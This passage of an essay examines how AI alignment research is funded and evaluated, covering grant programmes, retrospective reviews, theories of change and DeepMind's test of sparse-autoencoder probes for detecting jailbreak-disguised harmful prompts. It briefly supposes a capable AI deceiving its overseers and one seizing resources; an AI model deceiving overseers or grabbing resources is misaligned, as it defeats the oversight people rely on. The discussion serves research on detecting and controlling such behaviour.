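Founders have to articulate a "compelling theory of change", and Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI. But a team with pre-seed money may test several ideas and apply for seed funding within three months if one goes well, or conclude that it should join an existing organisation instead. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to treating the theory of change as revisable, because founders need one to get in but can then replace it.

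It would not suit the researcher with the uncertainty project. She wants to answer a question rather than run an organisation, and she needs $80,000, which is less than half the smallest pre-seed award.

### Most applicants fall at the first stage

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, for the second stage and funded 60. Roughly 94 percent of all rejections therefore came at the first stage.

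AISI staff helped only shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change, plans and budgets. AISI judged everyone else on the short version and gave them no individual feedback. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that a proposal had to pass all five criteria. An original, feasible idea from an excellent team would therefore fail if it had no pathway to impact, whether the team requested £50,000 or £1 million.

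AISI has not said how many proposals failed for that reason. Some of the rejected proposals were probably irrelevant to alignment and others came from people without the necessary skills, so the impact requirement might have excluded hundreds of good exploratory projects or hardly any.

It did not exclude abstract research. In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study a method of training AI models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope that more predictable training will make it easier to steer models towards safe behaviour. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI. AISI chose these examples to show the range of its grants, and all four researchers are well-known professors. An unknown applicant with an equally abstract idea may have found it harder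 to win funding, since AISI warned that it was less likely to approve people who could not show successful work in the field.

The sponsors probably helped newcomers to alignment most. An economist, for example, may know a lot about incentives but not which problems alignment researchers are stuck on. But the final panel reads an impact story that an insider has helped to polish, so the story is weaker evidence of the applicant's own understanding. AISI kept the sponsors off that panel so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.

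AISI's smaller grants have not been much more permissive. Its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000, and according to its *Grants* page, AISI wanted applicants to show "clear pathways to impact" for these as well. In 2024 it planned something closer to staged review, with about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants first and an invitation to submit larger proposals later. But even then, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, it gave priority to concrete, actionable ways of dealing with significant risks.

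Rejected applicants to the Alignment Project could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. In February 2026 AISI said that the next round would open that summer. It later said on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, which would have left anyone who had spent the spring collecting early results for a stronger application without the expected summer round. AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

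### Who pays while the work is going on?

Under staged review, a researcher who fails a review loses the next installment. If the funder pays only after the work is done, she may also not be reimbursed for money she has already spent. AISI normally pays Alignment Project grantees monthly, after the work is done, provided they have reported on their milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance.

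Suppose AISI funds the uncertainty project with £60,000, which the researcher spends evenly over six months, and takes a month to process each claim. She spends £10,000 in the first month and another £10,000 while she waits for the first payment, so she needs £20,000 from somewhere else. In general, she needs

monthly spending × (months between claims + months to process a claim)

If a disagreement about a milestone delays the first payment by two more months, she needs £40,000, or two thirds of the whole grant.

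The Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project was complete, which would have required her to find the full £60,000. About three months after launching it, AISI switched to monthly payments in response to feedback from potential applicants. It wanted to ease cash-flow problems, particularly for smaller organisations, and make it possible for more teams to take part. The change would cut the amount she needs to £20,000, which is still a lot for someone without savings.

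Such a delay barely affects a university, which pays its staff every month anyway. The cost is also small for anyone who can borrow. At 10 percent interest, borrowing £20,000 for six months costs £1,000, less than 2 percent of the grant. Payment in arrears has little effect on an established group's budget, but it can shut out a new group. AISI also rejects applicants whose finances look unstable, which is a sensible way to protect public money but puts new groups at a further disadvantage.

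Independent researchers can apply, and AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the grant. This solves the cash-flow problem only if the host pays the researcher before AISI pays the host. A host that does so takes on the risk that AISI will refuse the claim, so it also has reason to prefer a project that is likely to meet its milestones.

How much payment in arrears discourages exploration depends on how those milestones are worded. If the researcher promises to show that the model's internal signal predicts wrong answers, a negative result could cost her a month's pay. If she instead promises to test the signal on 500 questions and report what she finds, she earns the money whatever the result. Manso suggests paying for the activity when the funder can observe it, which would favour the second milestone. AISI's process allows for this, since AISI fits its monitoring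 to each project's length and value and typically has monthly calls with grantees.

She would still have to worry about what happens if she finds in month three that the signal tracks rare words and there is no point in going on. When a grantee can't complete a project, AISI holds a review and may end the funding or ask for a partial refund, unless there are valid reasons. An informative negative result should count as a valid reason. A researcher who has already spent her savings on the project would want that written into the funding agreement, but AISI says the agreement is typically not negotiable.

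Schmidt Sciences, which manages the multi-agent call, funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts. This presumably spares a team from financing each month's work itself, but it leaves funding for the second year uncertain. Schmidt Sciences can commit several years of funding at the start if a university needs it to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Otherwise, renewal depends largely on progress towards the goals in the original proposal. A team that abandoned those goals in month eight for something more promising would have to justify the change in month twelve, with the rest of its funding at stake.

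## What became of small grants to independent AI safety researchers?

Smaller funders have funded alignment research while asking applicants for much less explanation than the large calls do. The best known was the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, counts over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Many went to people without an employer.

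### Who decides, and on what evidence

The fund's managers spent most of their week on research or running organisations. In 2019 they chose grants by both independent voting and discussion. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants worth $12.2 million in the sixteen months to April 2023. The fund accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at first glance, and its median response time was 29 days.

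Managers sometimes backed researchers on little evidence. In the April 2019 round, one manager supported grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers, mainly because their research directions seemed promising and the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from talking to them. The manager had also founded a company with one of the three. Another $30,000 went to a researcher who had just left her job, although the manager who recommended her had read only a little of her work. If she applied again in six months to continue independently, that manager would want to read much more of it and find out how she had chosen her questions. This was an informal kind of staged review that postponed most of the scrutiny of impact to the second grant.

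When a proposal's likely impact took longer to explain, a manager might write the explanation. One proposal in the same round was to give teenagers at mathematics Olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel about scientific thinking. The manager discussed how the book affects its readers, why these teenagers were a good audience and whether the team could carry out the plan.

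Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, relies on regranting. Applicants post a public proposal, and any regrantor who likes it can fund it within days without asking a committee. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 regrants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle that began in April 2025, half of the 146 regrants were for about $6,000 or less, while the five largest made up more than a quarter of the money. Regrantors usually give their reasons in public, but these can be brief. The list shows a single sentence for one $100,000 regrant to a group that trains new AI safety researchers.

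The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also lets individuals approve grants. About 40 "speculators" can make "speculation grants" from budgets that total roughly $20 million. According to SFF (2025), a grant can arrive within a week of the request, though SFF doesn't guarantee a date. Applicants still have to submit a full application for SFF's next main funding round. SFF mostly makes these grants to charities, and an independent researcher would normally need a charity to host her.

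SFF's evaluators judge each speculation grant in the next main round, and their verdict changes the speculator's budget:

new budget = old budget − grant + (multiplier × judged value of the grant)

In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The evaluators decide that this did as much good as $33,000 of the best spending in the round. With a multiplier of 3, Alice gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 for her next grants. If they had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have had $180,000.

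This is an unusual attempt to hold grantmakers to account, but other grantmakers judge each speculator a few months later, when most research has produced little. SFF leaves Alice free to back an idea that the evaluators don't understand, but she will lose part of her budget if she does, even if the idea is right.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund regranting | SFF speculation grants |
|---|---|---|---|
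| Who decides | Part-time managers, together | One regrantor | One speculator |
| Speed | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 | Often a few days | A week at the earliest |
| What the applicant writes | An application to the fund | A public proposal | A full application for the main round |
| Status in late 2026 | Closed | Raising money for new budgets | Open |

The Long-Term Future Fund shrank before it closed. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's former head explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the parent charity. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and expects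 most grants to be below $150,000. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes far more small grants than any of them. By the same date it had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Applicants for up to $20,000 fill in a 15-minute form and wait five days on average. These grants are too recent to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from the older programmes.

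### Backing a person while doubting the agenda

The April 2019 round also included $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on alignment. Turner worked on impact measures, which have nothing to do with impact scrutiny. They are techniques for limiting an AI's side effects, so that a system told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and not take over the world's steel supply. His version penalises an action according to how much it changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals:

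penalty = average over other goals of | what the AI could achieve after the action − what it could achieve after doing nothing |

Seizing a steelworks would make the AI better at many things, so the penalty would be large. The penalty for making one more paperclip would be small, because that would hardly change what else the AI could do.

The manager who recommended the grant thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers the manager had spoken to agreed. The manager recommended it anyway because of how Turner worked. He had taught himself the mathematics, posting public reviews of the textbooks he read, and had started working on open problems long before he finished studying. The manager wanted other people to follow Turner's example and asked readers to treat the grant "only as an endorsement of the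 higher-level process".

Turner explained how his research would have an impact, and the manager funded him without believing the explanation. The manager still considered the research agenda. Other alignment researchers whom the manager trusted were excited about impact measures. Without their support, the manager would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches, and would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

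The manager seems to have been right about Turner, who later proved with colleagues that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open. He then worked on steering language models by changing their internal activity, and joined Google DeepMind. The doubts about impact measures also look reasonable, since few alignment researchers work on them today.

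Turner's career is weak evidence of what the $30,000 did, and better evidence that the manager could spot a good researcher. He already had a paid teaching post and was going to write his thesis on related questions. The grant gave him some terms without teaching, but someone so determined might have done nearly the same research without it, only later.

### What Sempere found

A famous grantee is also a poor guide to the other grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a June 2021 review by Sempere, covers all the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds except five, worth $195,000, where he saw a possible conflict of interest. The remaining 23 grants were worth $803,650, and their recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

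| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) | $47,983 |

Sempere's method was quick. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, mostly without contacting the grantees. He then judged whether each grant had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable.

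More than a third of the money went to grants about which he could find very little. He first took this as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six of these grants failed, 48 percent of the 23 met or beat expectations, and if all six succeeded, the figure is 74 percent. (Sempere himself speaks of a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to the share of the money.)

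The ratings don't measure how much the grants reduced the risk from AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, received $39,000, and his average viewership then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 views. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which nobody knew. Not all the grants were for research. The other example he published was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected.

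Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A colleague who had read the private, grant-by-grant version drew a similar lesson, stressing that having produced something valuable mattered more than looking prestigious. Sempere thought this suggested a system in which people first work for free, show they can do the work and get paid later, but he added that this has drawbacks. One is that only people with savings or spare time can work for free.

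In reply to a reader, Sempere said that most of the individuals doing research had visibly done well, and that the others seemed to have had less well-defined plans. That pattern would support asking for a theory of change, but he warned that he might be judging plans as vague because they had failed. He had also seen only the fund's short descriptions, not the applications, and some people with vague plans had done well. A fair test would need somebody to rate the plans without knowing the outcomes.

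### Is a high success rate good news?

Sempere found the results a little disappointing, though he thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that the results were so positive that the fund must be playing too safe. Another saw nearly equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant surprises, and took this as a sign that the fund knew roughly what to expect.

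The first two reactions differ because a few grants may produce nearly all the value. Three hypothetical funds illustrate how this affects a success rate.

| | Safe fund | Bold fund | Careless fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a grant succeeds | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Value of each success | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Average value per grant | 0.8 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no successes in 23 grants | Almost 0 | 31% | 31% |

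The bold fund does two and a half times as much good per grant as the safe one, but a review of 23 of its grants would find that it had achieved nothing nearly a third of the time. The careless fund succeeds as often as the bold one but does a fortieth as much good. Sempere similarly said in the discussion that a low success rate is encouraging only if the most valuable projects are also the most likely to fail.

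Sempere's categories also stop at "more successful than expected", so a grant that did slightly better than expected is grouped with one that founded a new field. As one reader pointed out, the table is compatible with a single grant producing 99 percent of the value, possibly even one of the disappointing ones. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the review's weaker parts.

The reader who suspected too much caution had a more specific worry. A fund that prefers proposals that look normal may systematically miss the outliers. If project values follow the Pareto distribution introduced earlier, with tail index α, then the best 1 percent of projects provide this share of the total value:

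0.01^(1 − 1/α)

The share is 10 percent when α = 2, 22 percent when α = 1.5 and 66 percent when α = 1.1. A fund that always rejected those projects because they looked strange would lose that share of the value, but its success rate would hardly change. In principle such a fund could do worse than a lottery, though the reader did not think this was true of the Long-Term Future Fund.

Sempere replied that most projects are not lottery tickets. A research group's impact can be small, large or enormous, and repeated modest successes are a reason to expect more from it, including a greater chance of enormous impact, while repeated failures are a reason to expect less. On this view, a funder can learn from a success rate even when the values of successes are very unequal. The reader's worry is most serious if the biggest successes come from a different kind of project, one that shows little until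 it suddenly works. Nobody has enough data on alignment grants to say which view is more accurate.

A larger review would help because a small sample can easily miss rare successes. If one grant in a hundred is a huge success, a set of 23 has a 79 percent chance of containing none, but 820 grants should contain about eight. One of the fund's managers said better public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had more time. A donor suggested spending 2 percent of the budget on an outside evaluator, which would have cost about $700,000 over the fund's lifetime.

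### One grant that paid for all the others?

Manifund has looked for huge successes among its grants and believes it has found one. In 2023 four of its regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. The team became an organisation called Timaeus, which merged in 2026 into a new organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million.

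The original grant was for exploration. According to Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, the team would succeed by finding out whether the agenda was viable and did not have to produce landmark results. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks it was viable but describes his understanding of the research as shallow. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that an application would not show. Two of the others then added money because of Hubinger's endorsement (Manifund, *Why self-fund your regranting*), so the four did not decide independently.

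Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the $143,000 regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 the team raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost by then.

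The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 percent of the credit for Resolution, the regrant no longer covers the cost of the programme. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. If each year's donors had received a fifth of the company, three later rounds would have cut the value of Manifund's stake to $3.9 million.

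A bigger problem is that the calculation treats money raised as value. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Manifund can observe how much Timaeus reduces the risk from AI. Early grants can also attract later ones whether or not the research is good. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a Dutch programme for young scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018). Over the next eight years, people who had narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research money as people who had narrowly lost, although reviewers had given both groups almost the same scores. Hoogland said public backing from Manifund's regrantors had played a significant role in helping Timaeus win later grants.

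He also said the money let the team start months earlier. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other funding anyway, and SFF did give it about $455,000 that autumn. The regrant may therefore have given Timaeus an earlier start and some credibility, which could be well worth $143,000, but the organisation would probably have existed without it.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes several other successes, two of them grants to individuals. Joseph Bloom had done six months of independent interpretability research when he received $25,000 to continue for another six. He released a software library that many interpretability researchers use, and now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. Rob Long got $7,200, enough to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs, and a year later founded an organisation that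 has raised more than $2 million. These cases show that very small grants sometimes come before important careers, but they can't show how often, because Manifund picked them from about 200 projects while it was raising money.

### Would they have done it anyway?

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, has repeatedly surveyed its former fellows. It currently gives each fellow twelve weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute. Fellows get more direction than independent researchers on grants, but it is similarly unclear whether the programme changed people's careers or chose people who would have succeeded anyway.

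Richards (2024) reported that 78 percent of the MATS alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. Only 72 people answered, 46 percent of those who had taken part in the first four programmes, so the true figure could be from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what the rest were doing. MATS now says that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded active startups in the field. In a later survey, which MATS (2026) itself describes as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their résumés. A stronger résumé helps the person who has it, but the field gains less if it only decides which of two equally good applicants gets a job.

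*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews the public evidence from 17 training programmes, including MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In a MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. These are probably the people most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so a high employment rate may partly reflect whom MATS selects.

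Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster. In an earlier survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and about a quarter said MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month. He added that Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of the programme's impact but had not published them. The surveys still depend on people guessing what they would have done otherwise.

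Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up most of the later careers. The comparison works best if scores near the cutoff are a poor guide to ability, and some evidence suggests they are. A senior researcher who had rated 60 junior AI safety researchers later found that the two who did best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". At MATS, scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows (MATS, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts*, 2026). The MATS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who got in with low test scores presumably had other strengths.

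Heavy-tailed outcomes are a problem for this design too. Someone who has run similar courses objected that a course exists mainly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison around the cutoff leaves them out, because nobody like them gets rejected. It would show what the programme does for the marginal fellow, which would help a funder decide whether to pay for more places but would be much less useful for deciding whether to have the programme at all.

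A lottery among all the good applicants would leave even the strongest to chance. Kidd resisted this for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. A small-grant fund has no such mentors, so it could draw lots among the proposals that pass a basic check, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does with its Explorer Grants.

The number of people needed for the usual 80 percent chance of finding a real effect depends on what effect the fund wants to detect.

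| Effect of the grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Share working in AI safety rises from 60% to 80% | About 80 |
| Share founding an organisation rises from 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| Share with a one-in-a-hundred success rises from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |

BlueDot makes enough grants in a year to measure the first two effects, but even the Long-Term Future Fund's entire history would have been too short to measure the third.

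## What does it take to treat a theory of change as a hypothesis?

It takes years to see how grantees' careers turn out, but a funder can find out much sooner whether the early steps in a theory of change are happening. Evaluators of social programmes have been developing ways to check those steps since the 1990s.

Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) uses the example of a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people and lists fifteen steps between the course and a steady job. People have to hear about the course, sign up, keep attending and learn something, and employers need vacancies that match what they learned. An evaluation that only counts jobs at the end can show that the scheme failed, but not whether the cause was bad teaching or a lack of vacancies. Weiss therefore wanted evaluators to collect data along the way, to find out which assumptions fail and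 where.

Few evaluators have the resources to test fifteen assumptions, so she advised them to skip those that earlier research had settled. People who evaluate programmes for smokers check whether the smokers quit, but not whether quitting improves health, because other researchers proved that long ago. Alignment has no proven link like this, so a project that passes every test of its early steps still depends on later steps that nobody has tested. Such tests can therefore give a funder a good reason to drop a project but only a weak reason to believe in it.

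### How theories of change became paperwork

Most large aid donors now require a theory of change. According to Valters's *Theories of Change in International Development* (2014), the practice seems to have begun with Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Valters studied how the Asia Foundation, a charity that works on governance and conflict, used the approach in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste.

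Many staff welcomed the chance to write down what they had long assumed. One programme director in the Philippines said he might go through three versions of his theory of change in a day. Other offices reopened theirs mainly when they had to submit it to DFID. Changing it was risky, because a donor had paid for the original plan. All the programmes that DFID funded under one agreement claimed they would improve relations between state and society, a DFID priority. In Timor-Leste, an academic adviser had deliberately made the theory "abstract" and "nebulous". Nobody could show that such a theory was wrong, so nobody could learn much from it. In Nepal, claims with little evidence behind them spread from the document to programme staff and then to the village mediators whose work it described.

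The logframe, a table of a project's activities, expected results and indicators, began as an aid to thinking and became a form to fill in. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, asked whether the same would happen to theories of change.

Governments do something similar on a larger scale when they change what they look like without changing what they do. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2013) call this isomorphic mimicry in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*. An alignment grantee could easily do the same by keeping a tidy theory of change, with a probability for each step and a date for the next revision, while running the experiments she would have run anyway.

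### Plan first, or adapt?

Andrews and colleagues propose that reformers start from a problem that local people want solved, instead of a solution that worked elsewhere. Staff would then experiment, get quick results and involve everyone whose cooperation the reform needs. An alignment funder can copy most of this, but it can get quick results only for the early steps in its theory of change.

Michael Quinn Patton came to a similar view through his work as an evaluator. In *Developmental Evaluation* (2010), he describes a five-year contract with a community leadership programme. He was to spend the first half helping to improve the programme and the second half judging whether it worked. But the client wanted to keep changing the programme, so he would have had no finished version to judge. He began working alongside the staff instead, giving them evidence as they decided what to do next,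 and called this developmental evaluation.

Patton (2016), in *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*, says that developmental evaluation suits problems with no known solution, but not organisations whose leaders need certainty or refuse to hear bad news. He also warns that some staff use it as an excuse for not planning, and that some funders ask for it and then, halfway through, demand an ordinary final verdict.

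Large American foundations had the same argument in 2014. John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell worked for FSG, a consulting firm that had promoted "strategic philanthropy", in which a foundation chooses a goal and funds planned steps towards it. In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, they argued that this approach suits problems with predictable solutions but not complex ones, where many people react to one another and nobody can predict what will cause what. They wanted foundations to let their strategies emerge as circumstances changed. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defended strategic philanthropy in *Strategic Philanthropy and Its Discontents* (2015). Its defenders hold that a good strategy has always included feedback and correction.

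Both sides accept that plans should change, but they disagree about how much it helps to write down a detailed prediction that will probably be wrong. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can check the prediction soon enough to act on the result, as one alignment team did.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

In 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into parts, and the team hoped that each part would stand for a concept people can recognise. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported an experiment that led them to cut this work back.

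They did not follow a formal procedure, but their experiment fits one that a funder could ask any grantee to use:

1. Write down the chain of steps and the assumption behind each.
2. Give each assumption a rough probability.
3. Choose one that is both doubtful and cheap to test.
4. State in advance which results would change the plan, and how.
5. Review the results on a date fixed beforehand.
6. Record what changed and why, and keep the old version.

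For sparse autoencoders, the first three steps might have produced this table. The probabilities are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that it holds | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| The parts match the concepts a model really uses | 40% | None, because nobody has a list of the true concepts |
| The parts allow something useful that simpler tools can't do | 50% | Experiments on existing models |
| Overseers can use the parts to catch a much more capable model deceiving them | 30% | Experiments on a model that does not exist yet |
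| Developers act on what the overseers find | 60% | Waiting for a real case |

Although the third assumption is the most doubtful, the second is the one to test. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would ever serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules.

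The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team compared it with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's parts. The team expected these restricted probes to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The team trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included new jailbreaks. The linear probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe that used a single part could not fit the training examples. One that used about twenty parts fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

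The team's earlier measures could not have revealed this, because they recorded how accurately the parts added up to the model's original activity and how few parts that took. An autoencoder can improve on both without becoming more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by another group that ran similar tests, also warns that this kind of accuracy may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

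#### How much should one bad result count?

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. An example may explain why. Suppose sparse autoencoders have an even chance of being a major advance, and that they would win a comparison like this 60 percent of the time if they are one and 20 percent of the time if they are not. A loss is then twice as likely if they are not a major advance (80 percent against 40), so it lowers the chance that they are one from 50 to 33 percent.

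By then, other projects had reported poor results on other kinds of probing, on removing knowledge from a model and on steering its behaviour. If each of these counted as much as the team's own result, the chance would fall to 20 percent, then 11, then 6.

The team can use the same numbers for the fourth step, setting a rule for changing the plan. Suppose another year of work costs 1 unit and produces 4 units of value if sparse autoencoders are a major advance, but nothing otherwise. The team should continue as long as the chance of a major advance is above 25 percent, so it should continue after one loss but stop after two. Working this out beforehand helps the team avoid panicking at the first bad result or explaining away later ones.

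However, four results from closely connected researchers are weaker evidence than four independent results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one of the other projects, and two of its five authors also worked on DeepMind's test. If all the projects relied on autoencoders with the same flaws, their results may reflect a single problem.

Kantamneni's group had little reason to want a bad result for SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says "we really wanted SAEs to win!" The group repeatedly found promising results, but the advantage disappeared when it searched harder for a simple method to compare them with. A grantee should therefore name the rival method before the test, and preferably let a sceptic choose it.

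#### What the team changed

DeepMind's team stopped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped the researchers find a flaw in their data, a benefit the experiment was not designed to measure. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts was responding to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so any probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, and the researchers corrected the data for both kinds of probe. The team said it would return to the subject if there were an especially important and tractable direction or significant progress on the technique's known flaws.

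The fourth step was the weak point. After the experiment, Smith and colleagues were much less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. They could think of several explanations for the loss. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, which would be a serious problem for detecting it and things like it. The autoencoder might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, in which case a better one might succeed. Or it might have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones. Each explanation calls for a different next step, so a grantee should list them before the experiment, when she has no result to defend.

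In her later work, Weiss drew a related distinction between the theory of how to carry out a programme and the theory of why it should work, as *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains. A training course can fail because the trainers don't turn up or because a lack of skills was never what kept people out of work. DeepMind's team likewise needed to know whether it had built poor autoencoders or whether the idea behind them was wrong.

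### Revision and rationalisation

One suspicion was that the autoencoders had done badly because nobody had trained them on a chatbot's replies. This could have been an excuse, but it implied that retraining them on conversations would help, and the team could test that. Retraining closed about half of the gap.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such changes in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He pointed out that scientists rarely give up a theory at the first contrary result, and that they are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They also suggested an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but they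 never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Both suggestions were legitimate revisions, because each gave astronomers a place to look. Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if each predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. He called the series degenerating if the revisions only explain failures that have already happened.

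A funder can apply the test to the uncertainty project after the researcher finds that the model's internal signal tracks rare words instead of truth. The researcher might then propose any of three revisions.

| Revised claim | New prediction |
|---|---|
| What remains of the signal tracks truth once she corrects for rare words | The corrected signal predicts wrong answers on 500 new questions |
| The signal is cleaner in larger models | Its link with rare words weakens as models grow |
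| Knowing how models handle rare words will help overseers anyway | None |

The first two are worth considering, although both may be wrong. The third may be true, but the researcher could have said it about any result.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme, because such programmes sometimes recover. He allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they were honest about its record. That is little help to a funder who has to decide in month six whether to continue a grant.

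Repeated revision also makes success less informative. Suppose again that an idea has an even chance of being good, and that good ideas pass a test 60 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent. The researcher may revise and try again up to three times.

| What the funder knows | Chance that the idea is good |
|---|---|
| It passed on the only attempt | 75% |
| It passed at some point in up to three attempts | 66% |
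| It failed twice and then passed | 43% |

An idea that passes on the third attempt is slightly less likely to be good than one that nobody has tested. A funder who sees only the final success, and assumes it was the first attempt, will put the idea's chance of being good at 75 percent. Avoiding this mistake is the best reason to keep every old version of the theory, as Valters (2015) recommends in *Theories of Change*. The calculation treats the three attempts as independent tests of one idea. If a revision replaces the idea with a new one, the earlier failures count for less, but the funder also has to estimate how promising the new idea was before it was tested.

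### What can a funder hold a grantee to?

A funder that allows the plan to change can't require the grantee to complete every original step, but it can require her to carry out the next test. She names in advance the test, the method she will compare against, the result that would count against her plan, and the date, and she reports the outcome whatever it is. She can't change the test once she has seen the result, though at the review she may change any later step, including the goal.

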